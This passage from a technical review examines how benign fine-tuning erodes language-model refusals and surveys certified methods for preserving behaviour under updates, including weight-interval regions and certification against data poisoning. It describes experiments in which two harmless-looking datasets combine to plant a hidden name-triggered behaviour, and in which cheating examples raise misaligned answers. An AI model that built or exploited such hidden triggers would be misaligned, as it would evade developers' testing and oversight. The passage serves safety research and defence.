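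| Model and number of safety examples | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 gradient steps. LoRA protected refusals well at first but much less as training continued. In the Qwen model with 256 safety examples, a developer who tested only the shorter LoRA run would have found almost no damage.

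Guo, Chen and colleagues also chose 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, these still raised the unsafe rate to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. Avoiding an obvious conflict at the start therefore reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. This is consistent with the idea of a bending path, but doesn't show that one occurred.

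Several experiments support the researchers' own explanation. They decoded the fine-tuned model's internal state after each layer into words. The signal for refusing still grew stronger through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. They then copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

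That figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. The state after the final layer almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal whichever layers were damaged. The smaller effect of copying states from earlier layers is more informative. Given an undamaged earlier state, the fine-tuned model's later layers did not produce an equally strong refusal, which suggests that at least some of the damage is in those layers.

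The ease of recovery is better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, lowered the unsafe rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. A fixed apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the models had probably kept much of that knowledge.

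In both explanations, sensitivity to damage is concentrated in a few directions, but they seem to differ on how sharp the curvature is in those directions. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of refusals to sharp curvature in the aligned model. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training made the curvature about 100 times flatter in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then made it 11.2 times sharper in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They interpret this sharpening as the cause of the damage.

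The sharper curvature could also be a result of the model becoming less confident in its refusals. Like EWC's penalty, the curvature estimate is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse. Safety training would therefore make the curvature look flat, and any loss of confidence would make it look sharper, whatever the cause.

The evidence for damage in the last layers is more direct, because it comes from changing real models and observing whether they refuse. But it doesn't explain why harmless training moves the weights in a damaging direction. Springer and colleagues' theory offers a possible reason, although nobody has yet observed the predicted bending in a language model. Both accounts could be true, since a curved path could end in weights that disrupt the last layers. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested only two mid-sized models, and their account, in which the model's knowledge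 stays intact, fits the short runs best. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama models also lost more than half of their MMLU scores, which points to a much broader loss.

### Two harmless datasets that do harm together

The effects of different training data may not simply add up either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The original model never answered in German after training on these lists alone, or after training only on lists written for other users without the German instruction. But after training on the 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, it gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

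Longer training does not explain this. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and training on 20 times as many such lists produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the first dataset, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so training can link German to either one. The request is the more prominent feature, so the model links German mainly to it, and nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists contain the same kind of request without the hidden German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the regression model, the strength of the German habit in conversations with Michael is

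L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)],

where p is the number of lists written under the German instruction, n is the number of ordinary lists, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking German to the request and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with q at 1, adding 100,000 ordinary lists to 5,000 German-influenced ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76.

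The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating at small tasks, under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of a dataset of the same size was cheating examples, and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the misaligned share rose to 15.7% under the passing-grade prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

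These experiments show that testing each dataset alone can miss the danger. A developer who trained a model on only one set of number lists would find no German answers, and would discover the problem only by training a model on both sets and testing it with the name Michael in the prompt. However, the experiments used small models and mixed the data in a single run, so they do not show that two separately approved rounds of training, one after the other, would have the same effect.

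## Regions of weights certified to preserve behaviour

Small changes can add up when developers compare each model only with the one before it. A fixed region of safe weights avoids this problem because it limits where the weights can end up. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with the behaviour they want to keep, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task, and look for a region around the current model's weights where every setting provably meets that requirement. Later training can take steps of any length as long as the weights stay inside the region.

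This satisfies their definition of a δ-safe update, which requires the updated model's average score φ to be at most δ whatever data the update used. In their experiments φ counts errors, so a δ of 0.1 means an accuracy of at least 90%. The region has to be large to leave room for learning, and it is difficult to prove that every model in it is good enough.

### Checking every model in a region at once

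A region contains too many models to test one by one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use box-shaped regions, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and apply interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight w₁ to get h, then computes a score of w₂h for the correct class and w₃h for a wrong one. Suppose also that the region of weights is a box in which w₁ lies between 0.98 and 1.02, w₂ between 1.9 and 2.1, and w₃ between 1.6 and 1.8. The correct score is then at least 1.9 × 0.98 = 1.862, and the wrong one is at most 1.8 × 1.02 = 1.836, so every model in the box classifies this input correctly.

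The method repeats this calculation for each test item, using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The certified accuracy is the share of test items for which the correct class still scores highest, and no model in the box can have lower accuracy on those test items. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

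Certified accuracy can be much lower than the true worst-case accuracy. If w₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 instead, no model in this wider box gets the item wrong, because both scores use the same h and w₂ is always larger than w₃. But interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, combining a low h in the correct score with a high h in the wrong one. This gives a correct score as low as 1.71 and a wrong one as high as 1.98, so the method counts the item as a possible error.

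### Searching for a region with room to learn

To find a large box, the search raises the value of

size of the box + λ × (δ − certified average of φ).

The search alternates between adjusting the limits of the box and adjusting λ, the penalty for breaking the requirement. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the search uses the average probability of the correct class instead. A final check then computes the certified accuracy. A poor search can produce a box that is too small to be useful, but the final check will not certify a box that fails the requirement on the test items.

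In one search of 1,000 iterations, the box kept growing, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. The search seemed to enlarge the box by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the decisive weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search. When new training begins, they pick the box closest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

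Some knowledge of the next task greatly helps a model learn it. In a two-task test with handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a small sample of second-task data to choose which weights could change, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. These figures are averages over 15 runs, and results varied widely between runs. The guarantee for the old task holds in every case, but it does not ensure that the model can learn the new one.

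### Enforcing the limit over many updates

Enforcing the box is simple. If a weight's permitted range is 0.2 to 0.5 and training proposes 0.7, the method sets it to 0.5. This works for any optimizer, any number of training steps and any data, including data from an attacker. The limit holds exactly, as premise 1 requires, and the interval bounds connect it to behaviour, as premise 2 requires.

When there are several tasks, the method computes a box for each and keeps the weights in the intersection. If the first task allows a weight to lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, the weight must stay between 0.4 and 0.5 from then on. Every earlier guarantee remains in force, which settles premise 3, but the permitted region can only shrink. If the model cannot reach the required accuracy on a new task without leaving the old region, the method cannot compute a box for that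 task.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of nested boxes with a method called InterContiNet. The method uses boxes because finding where regions of arbitrary shape overlap is computationally intractable. It begins each task with the widest box that fits inside the previous task's box, then shrinks it until certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy.

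In one test on pictures of clothing, the model classified 95.3% of the first task's items correctly. When the certified region had to preserve 95% of that accuracy, the model's accuracy on the task was guaranteed not to fall below about 90.5%. With a requirement of only 5%, the guaranteed minimum was under 5%, but measured accuracy still stayed above 90% throughout training, so a weak guarantee is not evidence that a model has forgotten a task.

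The table shows InterContiNet's average accuracy, in percent, after learning five tasks in sequence. Each task has two classes, from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In the "known task" version, the researchers tell the model which pair of classes to choose from. In the "shared labels" version, every task uses the same two labels, such as odd and even. In the "all classes" version, the model must choose among all ten classes.

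| Test | Plain training | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, known task | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, shared labels | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, all classes | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, known task | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, shared labels | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
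| CIFAR-10, all classes | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

The hard limit performed as well as EWC's penalty on weight changes, or slightly worse. Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in outputs, did better in four of the six tests but provides no guarantee. In the hardest version, all the methods performed far worse than a model trained on all the data at once.

### Experiments with certified regions

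Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the same kinds of test with their larger boxes. On Split MNIST, they averaged results over 100 runs of a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. All the continual-learning methods did well when the model was given the task's identity. In the two harder versions, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified method did about as well as EWC and Learning without Forgetting. In the odd-or-even version, it retained accuracy on the first task better than they did. InterContiNet's region tended to collapse, which put its certified accuracy close to its measured accuracy but left the model little room to learn.

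Storing old data helped considerably. It lets the method compute a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the tasks together, instead of relying on the intersection of old boxes. With a buffer of 15,000 examples, the method beat A-GEM, the gradient-projection method, in the version with all ten classes.

For the split version of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained an 18-layer network on the first task and updated only its last layer afterwards. The certified method's measured accuracy was competitive with that of the other methods, and consistently better in the version with shared labels (animal or not). In that version, the certified accuracy, which is a proven minimum, was lower than the accuracy that EWC and the other uncertified methods achieved.

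In the remaining experiments, which used text, the researchers trained a single linear layer to detect toxic comments from fixed numerical representations produced by several companies' language models. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets, keeping its weights within a certified region. Accuracy on the new datasets sometimes dropped slightly and sometimes equalled or exceeded that of an EWC baseline. The certificates often guaranteed that much of the original accuracy would remain. A similar test on classifying the sentiment of tweets in eight languages also gave results comparable to EWC.

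The comparison with EWC is hard to interpret because the baseline used one particular language model in each test, while the certified results came from several, so a better text representation could account for some of the successes. The certificates cover only a small classifier attached to a frozen language model, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present the results as evidence that guarantees of preserved alignment are achievable in real language-model applications. A single layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds. Each class has its own weights, so the worst scores for one input can all occur together, and the bound for that input is exact.

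The extra computation was modest. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region. EWC took 15 seconds and InterContiNet took 70.

### From test items to a claim about new inputs

Wołczyk and colleagues compute their guarantee on the training data, so it does not strictly cover new examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a correction for sampling. If N test items come independently from the distribution of interest, then with probability at least 1 − β, true accuracy is no lower than

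certified accuracy on the test items − √[ln(1/β) / (2N)].

With 10,000 test items and 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and the correction is 0.015. A certified accuracy of 95% on the test items therefore supports a claim of about 93.5% accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. The same correction covers every model in the box, including one chosen by an attacker, because the certified score is already calculated using the worst model for each item.

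However, the test items must not be used to choose the box, because the search can then fit the box to those items, just as training can overfit a model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset for the training step and the region search. A developer who wants to rely on the guarantee should keep a separate set for the final check alone. Saving several boxes also weakens the claim a little. For ten boxes to all be valid with 99% confidence, the correction for 10,000 items has to rise from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

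Smaller samples require a larger correction. When the researchers recompute a region from stored data, they draw 200 examples per task. At 99% confidence, the correction for 200 examples is about 11 percentage points, so a certified 95% would support a claim of only 84%.

Samples of these sizes can't rule out rare failures. If a model passed all 10,000 items, the exact upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 460 in a million at 99% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million items with no failures. Because the certificate assumes the worst model in the box for each item, every model in the box would have to pass all of those items.

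The guarantee also applies only to an average over a known distribution, so a model can meet it and still give harmful answers to a small share of prompts. A developer can fix this by certifying a separate requirement on dangerous prompts, since the definition allows any bounded score and any distribution the developer can sample from. But the certificate would not cover a new style of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the sample did not represent.

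### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Suppose each value in a layer is a sum of 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1/64 or −1/64. If every input is off by 0.001 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 0.001. Interval arithmetic uses the worst-case sign for every error, which gives 4,096 × 0.001/64 = 0.064. It does this for every output at once, so the range can become 64 times wider at each layer. After ten layers, the factor is about 10¹⁸. Lipschitz bounds for transformers become enormous for a similar reason.

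A range that starts in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the early weights contribute most to this growth. The search therefore gives them very narrow limits. In a deep enough network, the early layers effectively freeze, and the model can learn only in its last few layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified changes to every layer only in the small digit classifier.

In principle, a developer could apply the method to a model of any size by freezing most of its weights. Training only the remaining weights might be enough to add a new category to a classifier, but it would be much more restrictive for teaching a language model a new skill, which can require changes throughout the network. Regions with other shapes could match the true safe set more closely, but they take more computation.

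### Bounding what changed data can do

Abstract Gradient Training calculates every set of weights that training could reach if somebody changed a limited number of training examples, rather than choosing a safe region and keeping training inside it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for ordinary gradient descent.

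1. Every weight begins with a range of zero width at its starting value.

2. For each batch, the method bounds the gradient over all the weights currently in range and all the permitted changes to the batch.

3. It moves the lower and upper limits of each weight by the most extreme steps these gradients allow.

4. After the last batch, it finds the worst behaviour of any model within the final ranges, for example the highest possible success rate of a backdoor.

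If this worst case is acceptable, no permitted change to the data could have produced an unacceptable model. The method leaves training unchanged if an attacker can make only small changes to each affected example. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must clip each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could move the weights by any amount. Unlike differential privacy, the method needs no added noise, and its certificate applies to a single finished model.

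The ranges can only widen, even where real training would bring the possible models back together. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, clipping keeps every component of each example's gradient between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing one example per batch can then shift a weight by up to 0.002 at each step. After 1,000 steps the range extends by 2 in each direction, even without counting how earlier shifts change the gradients of the clean examples. That is very wide for a typical weight, so useful certificates require short training runs, small models or very few changed examples.

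Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the method to the removal of training data and to privacy, and replace boxes with more precise shapes. The most precise version requires solving a problem that becomes intractable for large models. The certificate holds only for a fixed data order, starting weights and training settings, so a different random order would need a new calculation. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) allows for randomness in training and certifies, with a stated probability, that the final weights stay in a safe set.

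### Accepting an update only after a test

A developer can also leave the step size unrestricted and decide afterwards whether to accept the result. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a way to do this for reinforcement learning. The user sets a minimum return, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the test shows with 95% confidence that the policy's return is above the minimum, the algorithm proposes it. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

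Separating the data is essential because if the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data and accepted whichever passed, its chance of accepting a bad one could rise to 10%. A search over thousands of policies would make the test almost meaningless.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, a simulated car climbing a hill, and advertising data from a large company. With the strictest test, the algorithm needed 900 recorded runs of the car task to propose a better policy, or 400 with a more careful search. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on that task, where 5% was permitted. They also tried Conservative Policy Iteration, the forerunner of trust regions. On the grid, it needed more runs than their graphs covered to make a single change. They note that its inventors meant the theory to explain how the method scales, not to provide a practical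 safety guarantee.

The risk of error still accumulates over repeated rounds. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over many rounds at twice the risk of a single round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to k times the single-round risk over k rounds. With a 5% risk per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, each test could allow only a 0.25% risk, which requires more data.

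The test estimates a new policy's return from runs of older policies. This requires multiplying probability ratios, and the products vary wildly when runs are long. The test also assumes that the environment does not change. A chatbot developer can avoid the ratios by having the new model answer test prompts before release, but the guarantee then covers only what those prompts measure.

### Changing a policy only where there is evidence

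The SPIBB method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) limits how far a new policy can depart from the old one where data are scarce. It counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must keep the old policy's probability for that action. For example, if the old policy chooses actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data contain enough examples of A and B but only three of C, the new policy must still choose C 20% of the time. It can move the other 80% entirely to A or B.

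Laroche and colleagues' method allows a very large change to the policy where the evidence is good and none where it is poor, whereas a trust region applies the same limit to both. They prove a bound that holds with high probability on how far the new policy's return can fall below the old one's, but at practical thresholds the bound is far too large to be informative. Their grid task has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. With a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the bound on the loss is more than 100.

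The experiments were much more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the average return on the grid but often learned disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because a lucky outcome made actions that appeared only once or twice look excellent. SPIBB almost always stayed at or above the old policy's return, except with low thresholds and very small datasets. On a simulated helicopter controlled by a neural network, thresholds of 8 or more improved even the worst 10% of runs.

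A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. It lacks the formal guarantee, but in the experiments it was usually safer and performed better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a limit that tightens gradually as uncertainty rises, and retains a proof of safety.

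This counting is hard to apply to language models because a long text almost never occurs twice. With exact counts, nearly every next word would fall below the threshold, so the model could hardly change. The helicopter experiment dealt with a similar problem by counting nearby positions as partly the same, but it is less obvious when two conversations are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the other.

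### Evidence for planned changes

A certificate can also help someone other than the developer trust an update. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, study how an auditor can estimate a property such as fairness between groups when the model's owner may keep changing the model. If the auditor certified a region of weights, the result would stay valid for every later version inside it, but the auditor would need proof that the weights were still inside.

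Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a system for proving that fine-tuning changed a trusted model only within set limits on the norm of the change, its rank or the number of weights changed. Meeting such a limit doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved, since even a rank-1 update can cause emergent misalignment. The proof would be better evidence about behaviour if the limit were a certified region.

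This kind of evidence has a practical use in medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices seek approval for future changes in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency asks for a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change it covers. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any deviation or change outside its scope still requires a new submission.

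The guidance asks for validation, which need not be a mathematical proof, but a manufacturer could use one. For example, it could plan to retrain the last layer of a tumour classifier for each new type of scanner and commit to keeping the weights in a certified region. The certificate would support a minimum accuracy for patients and scanners like those in the original test set. The manufacturer would still have to test the classifier on images from the new scanner, because the certificate would not show that the classifier works on them.
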